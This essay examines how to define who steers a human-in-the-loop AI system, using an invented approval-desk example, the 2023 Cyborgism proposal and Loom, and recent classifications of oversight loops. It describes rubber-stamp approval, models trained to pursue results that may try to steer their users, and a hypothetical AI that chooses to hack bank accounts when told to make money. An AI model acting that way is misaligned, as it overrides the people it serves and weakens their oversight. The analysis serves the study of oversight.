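# Formal definitions of agency and the problem of human-in-the-loop systems the human does not steer

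## What it means for a person in the loop to be the source of agency

A human-in-the-loop system combines human and machine steps, with a person contributing while it runs by making a decision, checking an output, giving feedback or labelling data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the act; and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. Regulators also rely on the idea, and the European Union's AI Act treats effective human oversight as a main defence against risk.

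But a person can be essential to a system while something else determines what the system does. The 2023 proposal *Cyborgism* warned of loops in which the human is "not the source of agency", and asked for a more formal account of agency that would identify them. Roughly, the source of agency is the party whose preferences steer what the joint system does. A small example shows why this definition is not enough.

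### The approval desk

Two experiments, A and B, are ready to run. Exactly one will succeed, and each has a probability of 1/2 of being the one. An AI recommends A or B and is right 90% of the time, whichever experiment is the good one. Nothing runs until a person presses a button marked A or B. (The desk and all calculations on it are illustrations made for this text, not published results.)

Three different people might sit there. The follower always presses what the AI recommends, and so succeeds 90% of the time. The random overrider disobeys on one run in ten, picked by dice. She succeeds when she accepts a correct recommendation (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or happens to reverse a wrong one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which makes 82%. The informed chooser knows independently which experiment will work, presses that button, and succeeds every time. Over a thousand runs the averages come out like this:

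| Person | Successes | Overrides | Overrides that rescued a run | Overrides that spoiled a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random overrider | 820 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Informed chooser | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The informed chooser departs from the AI exactly when the AI is wrong, which is 10% of the time. The random overrider also departs from it 10% of the time. In a log that lists each recommendation beside the button pressed, both people would have 45% of entries reading A and A, 45% reading B and B, and the remaining 10% split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement. No statistical analysis of such a log could tell the two people apart, however long the log was. Adding the results would distinguish them, since only ten of the random overrider's hundred reversals are correct. In many real jobs, though, the result arrives late or never, and an auditor has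 only the log.

Asking whether the system needs the person also does not help, because no experiment would run if any of the three were removed. The machine's official degree of independence does not help either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy by how far an agent is designed to run without its user taking part, and sorts systems by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The desk's design is the same whoever sits at it, so its level of autonomy in this sense is the same too.

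*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals are pro forma, the machine's real autonomy is higher than its stated autonomy. It proposes using rejection rates, edit rates and review times as part of the evidence. In the desk example, however, the informed chooser and the random overrider would both have a 10% rejection rate, so that measure would not distinguish them. The paper also proposes giving reviewers harmless but materially wrong recommendations, blocking the resulting actions, and counting how many of the recommendations the reviewers catch. This test works much better, because the informed chooser would catch all of them, the random overrider one in ten and the follower none.

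*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a different remedy, making the person commit to a judgement before the recommendation appears. The informed chooser would then be right every time, while the other two, with no evidence of their own, could only guess. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring that also supports this order, since people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them. A person could therefore begin a job as an informed chooser and end it as a follower, even though the buttons stayed the same.

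### Terms for describing the desk

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces its use in AI to a 1973 paper on a model of computation built from "actors", and notes that textbook writers were already complaining in the 1990s that nobody agreed on a definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows that two companies' current definitions still differ: OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition is based on a language model directing its own processes and use of tools. As a broad starting definition, an agent is a system whose behaviour is directed at outcomes. A timer that pressed A every morning would act, but it would not be an agent in this sense, because it would press A whether or not A worked.

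Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's pursuit of a goal explains or predicts its behaviour. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being on a rising scale and asks what increases along it. Suppose an observer predicts each press from the goal "run the experiment that will succeed". The prediction holds every time for the informed chooser, 90% of the time for the follower and 82% of the time for the random overrider. The follower may still care about success as much as the informed chooser does, since someone whose only evidence is a recommendation that is right 90% of the time does best by always accepting it. How well a goal predicts behaviour therefore depends on what the party knows as well as on what it wants.

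A decision rule, or policy, is the mapping from what a party observes to what it does. The follower's rule is "press what the AI recommends", and the informed chooser's is "press the experiment that will work". The random overrider's rule includes chance, which the definition allows. A rule covers situations that never came up as well as those that did, so a record of past presses doesn't fully describe it. If the AI happened to be right in all of ten runs (a chance of about 35%), the follower and the informed chooser would make the same presses despite having quite different rules.

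A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to represent how much a party wants it. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, then expected utility at the desk is the probability of success. Suppose instead that someone without independent knowledge values a success with B at 10 and a success with A at 1. When the AI recommends A, pressing A is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to her and pressing B is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so she presses B. She also presses B when the AI recommends it. Her record would look just like that of a person who values the two successes equally but wrongly believes that B always works. Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. Disagreement with the AI may therefore come from knowledge, from noise or from wanting something else.

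A causal graph draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The desk has four main variables: which experiment is the good one, what the AI recommends, which button the person presses, and the result. One arrow runs from the good experiment to the recommendation, because the AI has some evidence about it. Two more run into the result, from the good experiment and from the button. So far the graph is the same for everybody, and what differs is the set of arrows pointing at the button:

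- For the follower, one arrow, from the recommendation.
- For the random overrider, one from the recommendation and one from the dice.
- For the informed chooser, one from the good experiment, and none from the recommendation.

Intervening means setting a variable from outside and seeing what else changes. In Levine's example, seeing smoke makes fire more likely, but making smoke with a smoke machine need not. Similarly, at the desk, the probability that A will succeed rises to 90% when the AI recommends A unprompted, but stays at 50% when a technician forces the screen to show A. This difference is enough to distinguish the two people whose logs were identical. When the AI recommends A unprompted, the random overrider and the informed chooser each press A 90% of the time. When the technician forces the recommendation, the random overrider still presses A 90% of the time, but the informed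 chooser presses it only 50% of the time, because B is the good experiment half the time.

A person can also intervene on how a device connects to its surroundings. Levine imagines a thermostat whose output runs an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room cools, the thermostat triggers more cooling, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat moved the room toward its set temperature only as long as the mechanisms around it stayed the same.

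Entropy, finally, is average uncertainty about a variable. The calculation starts from surprise: an event of probability p has a surprise of −log p, so rare events surprise more. Someone who has read the AI's recommendation and wonders whether it is right faces a 90/10 split. In base-2 logarithms the likely case carries 0.152 bits of surprise and the unlikely one 3.322 bits, and the weighted average is

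0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

With natural logarithms the same sum gives 0.325 nats. Before the recommendation appeared, each experiment was equally likely to be the one that would succeed, which is an entropy of 1 bit, so the AI's advice removes a little over half the uncertainty. A bystander who has seen the recommendation and is trying to guess which button the person presses faces the same 90/10 split, and so 0.469 bits of uncertainty, if the person is the random overrider or the informed chooser. If the person is the follower, the bystander's uncertainty is zero.

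### Supplying the goal and making the choices

Suppose a person tells an AI system to generate money, and the system decides on its own to hack bank accounts. The "source of agency" could be the source of the goal, meaning the party that sets what the system is to achieve, or the source of the choices, meaning the party that decides how to pursue that goal. A person who gives an order to an obedient machine is the source of the goal only.

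*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines an agent as an object together with a goal, which often belongs to somebody else. By this definition, a cup that holds a person's coffee is that person's agent, although the cup chooses nothing. Goals can pass from one party to the next, but the chain has to start somewhere, so the paper adds autonomous agents, which generate goals from their own motivations. This lets us define the source of a goal as the agent at the start of the chain, regardless of how much skill or discretion is used further down. A person who asked for coffee would be the source whether a cup held the coffee or a robot planned a trip across town to fetch it.

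Much current writing on AI autonomy treats the goal as the human's almost by definition. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, the human owns the goal at all five levels. As the levels rise, the machine takes on more of the primary responsibility for turning that goal into action. It starts with execution at the lowest level, then adds forming tasks, then breaking the goal into parts, and at the top two levels interpreting what the goal means. A manager at the top level could truthfully say the goal was hers without having made any of the choices.

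The distinction between setting a goal and choosing how to pursue it also blurs when a goal has to be interpreted. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) observes that people often give AI agents incomplete goals in ordinary language, and raises the question of who may create or modify a goal. "Generate money" does not include "legally", and whoever fills that gap is arguably supplying part of the goal. A goal at one level can also be a means at another, as when a system seeks money in order to gain influence. Goal and choice can be clearly separated only once somebody has fixed the level of description. This is easy at the desk, where the goal is to run the experiment that will succeed and the choice is which button to press.

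Ordinary judgement seems to respond to the difference. The money-making story comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), in which British and American participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party had caused the losses in different versions of the story. When the human specified both the goal and the hacking, the human averaged 82 and the AI 62. When the human set only the goal, the human averaged 51 and the AI 80. When the AI set the goal as well, the ratings were similar, at 48 and 78. Participants gave the higher causal rating to whichever party chose the means, and whether the AI also set the goal made no significant further difference. The story somewhat favours this result, because in the second version the goal was innocent and all the wrongdoing lay in the means.

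In one version with the roles reversed, the AI told a human both what to achieve and how, and the human carried it out. Participants still rated the human as the greater cause, above 80 against less than 60 for the AI. They may have reasoned that a person can refuse. But the result suggests that if something went wrong at the approval desk, many people would see whoever pressed the button as the main cause, even if that person had always followed the AI's advice.

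If the person at the desk also supplied the goal, then the follower, the random overrider and the informed chooser are all equally its source, and they differ only in how the choices are made. The follower leaves every choice to the AI, the random overrider does the same except in one run in ten, which she decides by dice with no goal guiding the choice, and the informed chooser makes every choice herself. A person can also make every choice without supplying the goal. Suppose the AI had drawn up the shortlist from a hundred candidate experiments and had picked A and B because they were cheap. The informed chooser would still choose correctly between them every time, but someone else's goal would have determined her options.

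## The cyborgism proposal and its unmet need for a definition

Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Cyborgism* in February 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. They wanted to speed up alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. OpenAI had recently released a plan in which language models would do most of that research while humans supervised. Dupuis and janus thought that building such research assistants would hasten the arrival of the dangerous AI that alignment researchers worried about. They proposed instead leaving the models without goals and having a person direct them.

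### A model that predicts and a person who steers

The proposal starts from an account of base language models, which have learned only to predict text. Given a document so far, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the document and runs the model again. Dupuis and janus call the model a simulator because repeating these steps continues a text in the way that similar texts tend to go. The model may produce the lines of a scheming character, but they hold that it has no preference about how the story ends and never makes a worse prediction now to get a preferred document later. They concede in a footnote that the model may do some of the computation for later tokens in advance, but this is different from choosing the present token to influence later ones.

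In early 2023 the base models of OpenAI's GPT series had obvious faults. They drifted away from any goal, lost track of long documents, had no information about the present except what the prompt contained, and produced text of wildly varying quality. *Cyborgism* treats each fault as an opportunity. Text with no fixed goal is easy to redirect, a model with no memory can provide a fresh approach to a problem, and varied output includes an occasional excellent idea for a reader willing to discard the rest. *Cyborgism* also argues that repairing the faults would mean adding the missing pieces of an autonomous agent, so it is safer for a human to provide those pieces.

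The cyborgism post describes agency as a journey through a mental landscape. Most steps in a train of thought follow from habit or from the structure of the subject, and only some depend on what the thinker wants. Preferences make a thinker an agent by affecting the path at critical points. One nudge achieves little, but many nudges in the same direction can decide where the journey ends. In what the post calls a cyborg, a human and a model both contribute thought, but only the human's preferences coordinate it. The human is in control because she is "the only one steering", and being the strongest party would not be enough.

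The opposite case is the genie. The post borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's distinction between agents, genies and oracles. An agent with the built-in goal of stopping global warming pursues it without further instruction. A genie writes and sends an angry letter to the coal industry when ordered to, then waits for the next order. An oracle only answers questions, such as how best to stop global warming. A genie needs nearly all of an agent's skills to carry out orders well, so the post regards work on genies as work on agents. It extends the argument to oracles, which must also break problems into parts and keep working on them. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction that Dupuis wrote with ukc10014 and Jozdien later in 2023, repeats the worry that an oracle might "smuggle in" features of an agent.

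One commenter objected that the post elsewhere describes its genie as going off to optimise the world, which is closer to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign, since a genie stops after each command. The distinction matters because a person who gives a series of short orders can change direction with each one, but has no later chance to do so after giving a single open-ended order.

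### Loom

The post's model tool is Loom, a text editor that janus built for GPT-3. It stores writing as a tree of alternatives, and a session goes roughly like this:

1. The user writes an opening and asks the model for several continuations.
2. She reads them side by side and picks one to develop.
3. She edits it if she wants to, cuts it off where it goes wrong, or adds a few words.
4. She asks for a new set of continuations from that point.
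5. If the branch disappoints her, she returns to an earlier point and grows another.

socketteer, in *loom*, a public code repository for the editor, lists commands for all of this. One saves an edit as a new branch, so the original survives. Another steps through the tokens that the model could have produced in place of the one it did.

In an appendix to the post, janus describes generating fewer than five continuations on average, but sometimes more than 100, before choosing one, and then choosing again within a paragraph or so. Janus contributed mostly by selecting continuations, and often wrote only half a sentence or a single word when adding text. The largest tree of continuations was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch was about 300.

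Small choices like these add up quickly. Someone who picks one of four continuations a hundred times selects one path out of 4^100, or about 10^60. Rolling dice would also select one path, so the number of choices doesn't show that anybody steered. To count as steering, the choices must consistently favor one direction, and those of the random overrider at the approval desk don't.

Selection also works only if the model's continuations vary enough. If one continuation in twenty has the quality the user wants, the chance that at least one of five has it is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, and with a hundred continuations it rises to more than 99%. If further training makes that quality appear only once in a thousand continuations, the chance of seeing it at all in a hundred is less than 10%. This helps to explain why Dupuis and janus wanted base models. They argued that training on human feedback narrows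 what a model produces and filters everything through preferences that the user cannot inspect. The user would still make every selection, but from a range already narrowed according to somebody else's preferences.

It is hard to say who was steering when the idea for Loom emerged. While janus was using an earlier interface, a character in a generated story interrupted a fight scene to describe a "Loom of Time". janus split the story, had another character ask about it, and found an operating manual for such a device in one of the resulting branches. janus already wanted an interface with branches and had chosen which text to keep, but had not expected a manual. janus found the nature of the control "mysterious". If this was steering, a person can steer towards something they could not have described beforehand.

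### Four tests that fail

*Cyborgism* left the formal account of agency to future work, although its authors knew that their central idea was imprecise and called the risk of building the wrong kind of loop "significant". Until someone did that work, the main safeguard would be the researchers' own good judgement.

That is a weak safeguard, because the system is influencing the thinking of the person who must judge whether she is still in charge. One commenter recalled sessions in which the barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text disappeared, much as a player stops noticing the game controller. janus replied that this was familiar and that some of the interfaces were designed to cause it. Seeing several continuations at once helped janus keep some distance, since it showed how arbitrary each one was, but it is still hard for users to check the influence of a tool that feels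 like part of their own mind.

A researcher who wanted something firmer than judgement might try one of four natural, simple rules. The post warns against using the first two as excuses for having built an agent.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, is a standard way of producing goal-directed behaviour, but a system can be goal-directed without it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how ordinary software can make an agent out of a model trained mainly to predict text. The software gives the model a user's goal and a list of tools, and the model writes an action. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and prompts the model for the next step, repeating this until a stopping condition is met. This works because human writing contains many records of people pursuing goals, and continuing such a record well involves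 continuing to pursue the goal.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that a system with no power to act can still shape what people do by shaping their beliefs, options and priorities. The AI at the approval desk, for example, cannot act without approval. Suppose its designer has made it favour experiment B, so that it recommends B on every run and the follower approves B every time. Over a thousand runs she can expect 500 successes instead of 900, even though every run will have a human approval on file. Approval gives a person an opportunity to steer. How often people take that opportunity is an empirical question, and there is now data on it from coding agents.

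Power over the machine is no better as a test of who is steering. Suppose the follower could also switch the AI off, replace it or overrule it whenever she liked, while the AI could only put a letter on a screen. She would be much more powerful than the AI, but the letter would still determine which button she pressed. Her unused power can matter if she would use it in some circumstances, such as after a long run of failures, but then her decision rule is no longer the follower's. The weaker party can also be the one steering. In Loom, the model writes nearly all the words and has far broader knowledge than the user, but the user's few selections may still set the direction.

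Finally, the human may have given the order, but the owner of a genie also gives orders. If she asks for an angry letter, the genie decides whom to accuse, of what, and in what terms. Like the person who told an AI to generate money, she supplies the goal but doesn't make the choices. She may not even supply the goal. If she asks an AI what she should get done this week and types its answer back as a command, the order is hers only in the sense that she typed it.

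"The only one steering" is a better criterion than any of these because it concerns what determines the choices, but it is hard to apply even at the desk. One follower might obey the AI because she wants the experiment to succeed and knows that the AI is usually right. If she had wanted it to fail, she would have pressed the other button each time, so her preferences affect the path at its critical point, as the post requires. A second follower might obey out of habit and would press the same buttons whatever she wanted. The two would leave identical records, and the post gives no way to tell them apart. It is also unclear whether the first follower is the only one steering, since the AI's recommendation still determines the choice between A and B on every run.

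### Why useful tools drift towards delegation

*Cyborgism* argues that useful tools tend to take the steering away from people. If so, a vague criterion matters more. There are exceptions, such as making Wikipedia more accurate, which makes it more useful without making it more of an agent. The authors hoped to find more such improvements, but admitted that nearly every way of making a system more useful seemed to involve some agency.

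The cyborgism proposal uses a missile as an example. An engineer can make the missile more accurate by smoothing its shape or letting the operator adjust the launch angle more finely, but wind and vibration after launch still limit its accuracy. To overcome this, the engineer installs a computer that corrects the missile's course towards the target. The human still picks the target, but has handed over a little goal-directed behaviour. According to the proposal, the further an engineer goes in this direction, the more the tool becomes an agent in its own right.

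The example also shows where the pressure to delegate comes from. However careful a person is at launch, she can't correct for a gust that hasn't happened yet. Delegation helps whenever useful information arrives after the person's last chance to act, or faster than she can respond to it.

Commenters on the post raised a related problem about speed. Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup from handing part of a job to a faster machine. If the machine does a fraction p of the work in no time at all, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − p). Delegating half the work can speed up the job by a factor of at most two, delegating 90% by at most ten, and delegating 95% by at most twenty. The gain from removing another human step therefore grows as fewer remain, and a Loom user's reading and selecting of every paragraph is the kind of slow step a competitor would want to remove. A defender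 of the proposal agreed that autonomous agents would eventually win, but thought it was still unclear how far human-steered systems could go first. The critic who had raised Amdahl's law replied that even a 50% gain in the rate of research would be very surprising.

Each selection in Loom records a human preference. If cyborgism succeeds, developers may also be tempted to train a model on these records so that it can make the selections itself. The post warns against automating human agency this way, but janus's wish list in the appendix includes models trained on users' interaction data and feedback. The main text suggests something similar to bring a model more "in sync" with its operator, though a footnote says this could slide into making the model more agentic.

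### Objections and replies

The most relevant objection was that nobody knows how to say whether a person retains control over the cyborg she becomes part of. Dupuis agreed that this was important and asked whether the critic thought cyborgs were worse in this respect than other human-in-the-loop systems. He said that answering the question seemed critical to building systems in which the human stays fully in control. The critic suggested a clean, well-understood interface between human and AI, but recognised that this was a lot to ask. Such an interface would help an observer see who contributed what. But the approval desk already has a clean interface, and an observer still cannot tell the informed chooser from the random overrider by reading its log.

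Another exchange questioned whether control has to belong to either party. One commenter thought the person could be in control, the machine could be in control, or the outcome could be something in the middle, and that only the first was likely to be safe enough. Another replied that a failure might look less like a power struggle and more like a new goal that neither part had at the start. For example, a user might keep choosing the most dramatic continuation while the model follows drama with more drama, until the story ends in a catastrophe that neither was aiming for. *Cyborgism* leaves room for this possibility, since a footnote describes the human and AI together as functioning as an agent. In such a case, the question of which party is the source of agency may have no good answer.

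A longer, broadly sympathetic comment argued that the claim about human steering contains an important truth but is false without conditions. The user chooses between continuations, but the model determines the course within each one. The commenter asked how to account for the human values already present in the model's output, and for simulated characters that do seem to pursue goals. Even if a base model has no single set of preferences, as the authors claim, its output isn't necessarily neutral. Another critic gave the example of a model whose output states that men are doctors and women are nurses. If every continuation has the same slant, the user may never notice that there was a choice. I think this is the most damaging objection, because it applies even if the simulator theory is entirely correct.

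### From simulators to agents

The post's claims about GPT models are now dated. janus worked almost entirely with base models such as davinci and code-davinci-002, and intensively for only about six months. Even at the time, the evidence that the method worked was mostly anecdotal. janus reported that GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment research, and that the main benefit was a better understanding of how such models behave.

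Since then, developers have added most of the missing pieces. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes the usual arrangement, in which software around the model stores memories, retrieves documents, runs searches and retries failed steps. These additions address the model's tendency to lose the thread, its lack of knowledge about the present and its unreliability, all of which the 2023 post described. Developers also increasingly use reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, rewarding the model for results. The model then learns to make decisions that the surrounding software used to make, such as which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from an error.

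Developers now train and sell the leading models as agents, so the simulator premise no longer describes the tools most people use. People can still work in the original way, using socketteer's instructions for connecting Loom to a version of Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, on their own computers. But the proposal's simplest safeguard was to pair a person with a model that had no preferences to steer by. A model trained to pursue results may also try to steer, so keeping the human in charge requires a way to tell whose preferences determine the outcome.

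## Two classifications of the loop by its structure

One way to investigate whose preferences determine the outcome is to examine which steps in the system's design wait for a person and what her input can change. An engineer can often read these facts off a diagram before the system is used, which would make them a convenient basis for rules about which systems to avoid. Two recent classifications start from these facts, one using the language of causes and the other using ideas from the theory of computation.

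### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a person "in the loop" of a decision process if the process can never produce an effective output without her contribution. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces its output by default but she can step in to prevent, modify or override it.

A small design change can turn one into the other. Baum and Laux's example comes from an influential scale that ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it does so unless the human objects within a limited time. The two levels are only one step apart on the scale, but if the human falls asleep, the level 5 system stops and the level 6 system carries on.

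All three people at the approval desk are gates, since nothing runs until somebody presses a button. This includes the follower, who never departs from the recommendation, because Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine". Their definition in effect makes precise the question of whether the system needs the person, and at the desk it leads to the same unhelpful answer as that question.

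Suppose a technician rewires the desk so that the recommended experiment starts by itself after a minute unless the person presses the other button. Everyone is now classed as a switch. The follower no longer needs to be there, but all three success rates stay the same. So people who steer very differently can share a class, and a person can change class without steering more or less.

Baum and Laux have a finer notion for single outputs, under which a switch who steps in becomes necessary for the result she brings about. At the rewired desk, applying this notion amounts to counting overrides, which cannot distinguish a person who overrides at random from one who makes an informed choice.

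A switch does not have to act during the run. Someone who reads the desk's log every Friday and has the AI retrained is also on the loop, though she can only affect later runs. So is a manager who sets limits in advance, for instance on which experiments the AI may recommend, and revises them after seeing how the system behaves. This manager may have the most influence over what the system does without being the person at the button. Baum and Laux think this kind of control may still work when AI agents act too fast for anyone to supervise each step.

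Whether a person is a gate also depends on the decision, so the claim that a system has a human in the loop is incomplete until someone names the decision. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that must ask before changing lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. She is too slow to be either for emergency braking, although she may be able to adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. Similarly, if the AI alone draws up the desk's shortlist, the person is a gate for running an experiment but has no role in deciding which two she sees.

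### Judgement formed with or without the system

Two people in the same causal position can still think in very different ways, so Baum and Laux add a second dimension. They ask whether the person could, in principle, have formed a judgement with the same content independently of the machine. If she could, human and machine are complementary; otherwise, they form a hybrid.

Their example of the first is a judge who receives a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judge weighs the score alongside legal reasoning and knowledge of the case, and could have reached a view on parole without it. Their example of the second is a surgeon who sees the patient through an augmented-reality overlay that combines earlier scans, live sensor data and the AI's classification of tissue. The overlay shows her boundaries and danger zones she could not otherwise see, and she could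 not reach the same judgement by thinking without it. The judge and the surgeon are both gates, because neither a sentence nor an incision happens without them.

Switches can also be of either kind. An operator is complementary when she watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and uses her own knowledge of the warehouse to decide when to step in. A doctor overseeing an early-warning system in intensive care may also start out complementary, but after long use she may learn to see danger as the system's models represent it. She will then see it that way even when she overrules the system. Baum and Laux consider this precarious because an overseer needs some ability to assess the system that does not come from the system itself.

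This dimension is closer than the first to the question of who steers. The informed chooser is clearly complementary. The follower is harder to place. Anyone could reach the judgement "A will probably work" from other evidence, so the test classes her as complementary too. But Baum and Laux also describe complementary partners as each forming decisions autonomously, and the follower forms none. Because the test is about what someone could conclude "in principle", with evidence she doesn't have, it reveals little about where her actual conclusion came from. The test also doesn't cover the random overrider's reversals, which involve no judgement at all.

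### The person as an oracle

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify systems by the queries the machine sends to the person. They start from the oracle machine, an idea from the mathematical study of what computers can compute.

An ordinary abstract computer follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on a tape. An oracle machine has a second tape for questions. Whenever it enters one of its special states, the answer instantly replaces the contents of that tape, and the machine continues. The answers are the values of some function f, which may be one that no program could calculate, and the definition leaves open where they come from. When the machine halts, the contents of the question tape are its output.

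Whether a machine can solve a problem with an oracle's help can depend on whether it can keep computing after it receives an answer. Suppose an oracle can tell whether any given program will run forever, and we want to know whether a program will eventually stop. A machine that can keep computing asks the oracle and reverses the answer. If the machine must return the oracle's answer unaltered, it cannot solve the problem, because it would need a general procedure for turning each program into another that runs forever exactly when the first one stops, and no such procedure exists. Mathematicians call the restricted method a many-one reduction and the freer one a Turing reduction.

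In the version by Chiodo and colleagues, the developer supplies the machine and the human supplies f. The developer decides when the system asks a question and what it does with each possible answer, but has little or no influence over the answers themselves. The formalism includes no assumptions about their quality. The human may be tired, change her mind, choose her moral outlook for the day by flipping a coin, or answer by dice, as the random overrider sometimes does.

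A system could ask questions and ignore the replies, so Chiodo and colleagues need a way to exclude questions whose answers make no difference. They represent the computation's possible courses as a tree that branches wherever different answers would change its course. A question is a "real query" if the tree branches there and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. Asking someone whether to check the left-hand file first is not a real query if the result will be the same either way.

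Whether a query is real can depend on what else the machine asks. In one of their examples, a machine must find a whole number n, the sum of two unknown whole numbers m and k. Learning that m is even rules out no value of n, so that question is not real. If the machine then asks whether k is even, the answer determines whether n is even, so the second question is real. Without the first question, the second would not have been real either. An inspector therefore can't certify a system by checking its prompts one at a time.

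The number of real queries yields three classes:

- Trivial monitoring has none. The person can let the machine finish or make it stop, and stopping does not count as an output.
- Endpoint action has exactly one, at the very end, and the person's answer is the output.
- Involved interaction has more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance.

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate all three with a route planner. In the first version, the driver enters a start and a destination, the planner shows a single route, and the driver follows or ignores it. In the second, the planner offers several routes, with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. In the third, the driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling, what she needs to bring and whether anyone is coming with her, and each answer affects what it asks next.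 It may propose a train, a date nearer the sibling's birthday, or no journey at all.

The border between the last two classes is less clear than the example suggests. If the planner used twenty yes-or-no questions from a fixed list, it could in theory replace them with one final menu of 2^20 (1,048,576) routes. Mathematically, this is close to an endpoint action, though nobody could use such a menu. Chiodo and colleagues accept that there are many intermediate types and focus on the extremes.

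They recommend involved interaction wherever possible, and their argument is partly mathematical. With the same person answering, a machine that can ask repeatedly can solve every problem that a machine limited to one final question can solve, and some that it can't. The person also gets more chances to bring in her values and to notice a mistake before it reaches the output. But the argument shows only what involved interaction makes possible, not what a particular system achieves. Loom, the branching text editor from the cyborgism proposal, is a clear case of involved interaction, since each choice of continuation determines what the model writes next. The objection that every continuation might share the same slant still applies, because the query is real as long as the continuations are different texts, even if they don't differ in the respect that matters.

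### What the interface permits

Every person at the approval desk performs an endpoint action. The AI does its work and then asks the person to choose A or B, and the answer determines which experiment runs. As with gates and switches, the follower, the random overrider and the informed chooser all fall into the same class, because the class depends on what the interface would do with each answer, and all three have the same two buttons.

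The two classifications are not versions of each other, however. Chiodo and colleagues match trivial monitoring with being "on the loop", but on Baum and Laux's definition a person who must press "proceed" before anything happens is firmly in it. Crossing the two distinctions gives four possible desks:

| | She can choose A or B | She can only proceed or halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing runs until she acts | Gate, endpoint action | Gate, trivial monitoring |
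| The recommended experiment runs unless she acts | Switch, endpoint action | Switch, trivial monitoring |

Moving between the rows need not change any result, but moving between the columns does, because it changes which outcomes the human can bring about. Suppose the desk offers only "proceed" and "halt", and a halted run is over. In a thousand runs, the follower still gets 900 successes and 100 failures. The random overrider, who now halts one run in ten, gets 810 successes and 90 failures. The informed chooser halts the 100 runs in which the AI is wrong. She avoids every failure but gets only 900 successes instead of her earlier 1,000, and more knowledge would not increase that number. If the designer had made the AI recommend B every time, nobody at this desk could run A.

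A rule against systems that offer only "proceed" or "halt" would exclude a whole class in which the person cannot choose the direction, whoever she is. I think this is the most useful thing either classification contributes to the question "Cyborgism" left open. The rule wouldn't exclude every system the person doesn't steer, because a system can have buttons for both A and B without the person being the one who chooses between them.

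Halt buttons are still useful. If a failed experiment would destroy the laboratory, the informed chooser with a halt button prevents every disaster, and Chiodo and colleagues call stopping the machine a crucial safety role. An interface can be excellent for preventing harm and useless for steering, or the reverse. The loop's class also depends on what happens after a halt. If the AI had to offer the other experiment next, the informed chooser could get A by refusing B, and her refusal would become a real query.

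### How loops fail, and who gets the blame

Because the class says so little about how a system performs in use, Chiodo and colleagues pair it with five categories of failure:

1. The machine components, as when a system gives biased or erroneous outputs.
2. The process and workflow, as when a person has too little time or power to intervene.
3. The interface between human and machine, including incomprehensible outputs and poor training.
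4. The human component, including fatigue, lack of courage and automation bias (undue trust in a machine's output).
5. Outside circumstances, such as unreasonable laws or workplace pressure.

The categories came from one author's ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which the team then compared with the published literature. This is a reasonable way to build a checklist, but it doesn't measure how often each failure occurs. Developers repeatedly told the author that a given problem would be human error, and so not their responsibility.

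The five categories are meant to make that answer harder to give. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and an employee at the wheel was supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about human reaction time. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Chiodo and colleagues find failures in all five categories, including the legal one, because the law held the employee liable and not the company. They class the arrangement as trivial monitoring. That is debatable, since a driver who takes the wheel can steer as well as stop, although the warning left the employee almost no time to do either.

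An endpoint action concentrates the risk in a single exchange. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in 2019, the alarm system sent a short message that did not give the fire's exact location to an employee on his third day in the job. A guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. The human had the power to make the final decision throughout, but lacked the information to use it.

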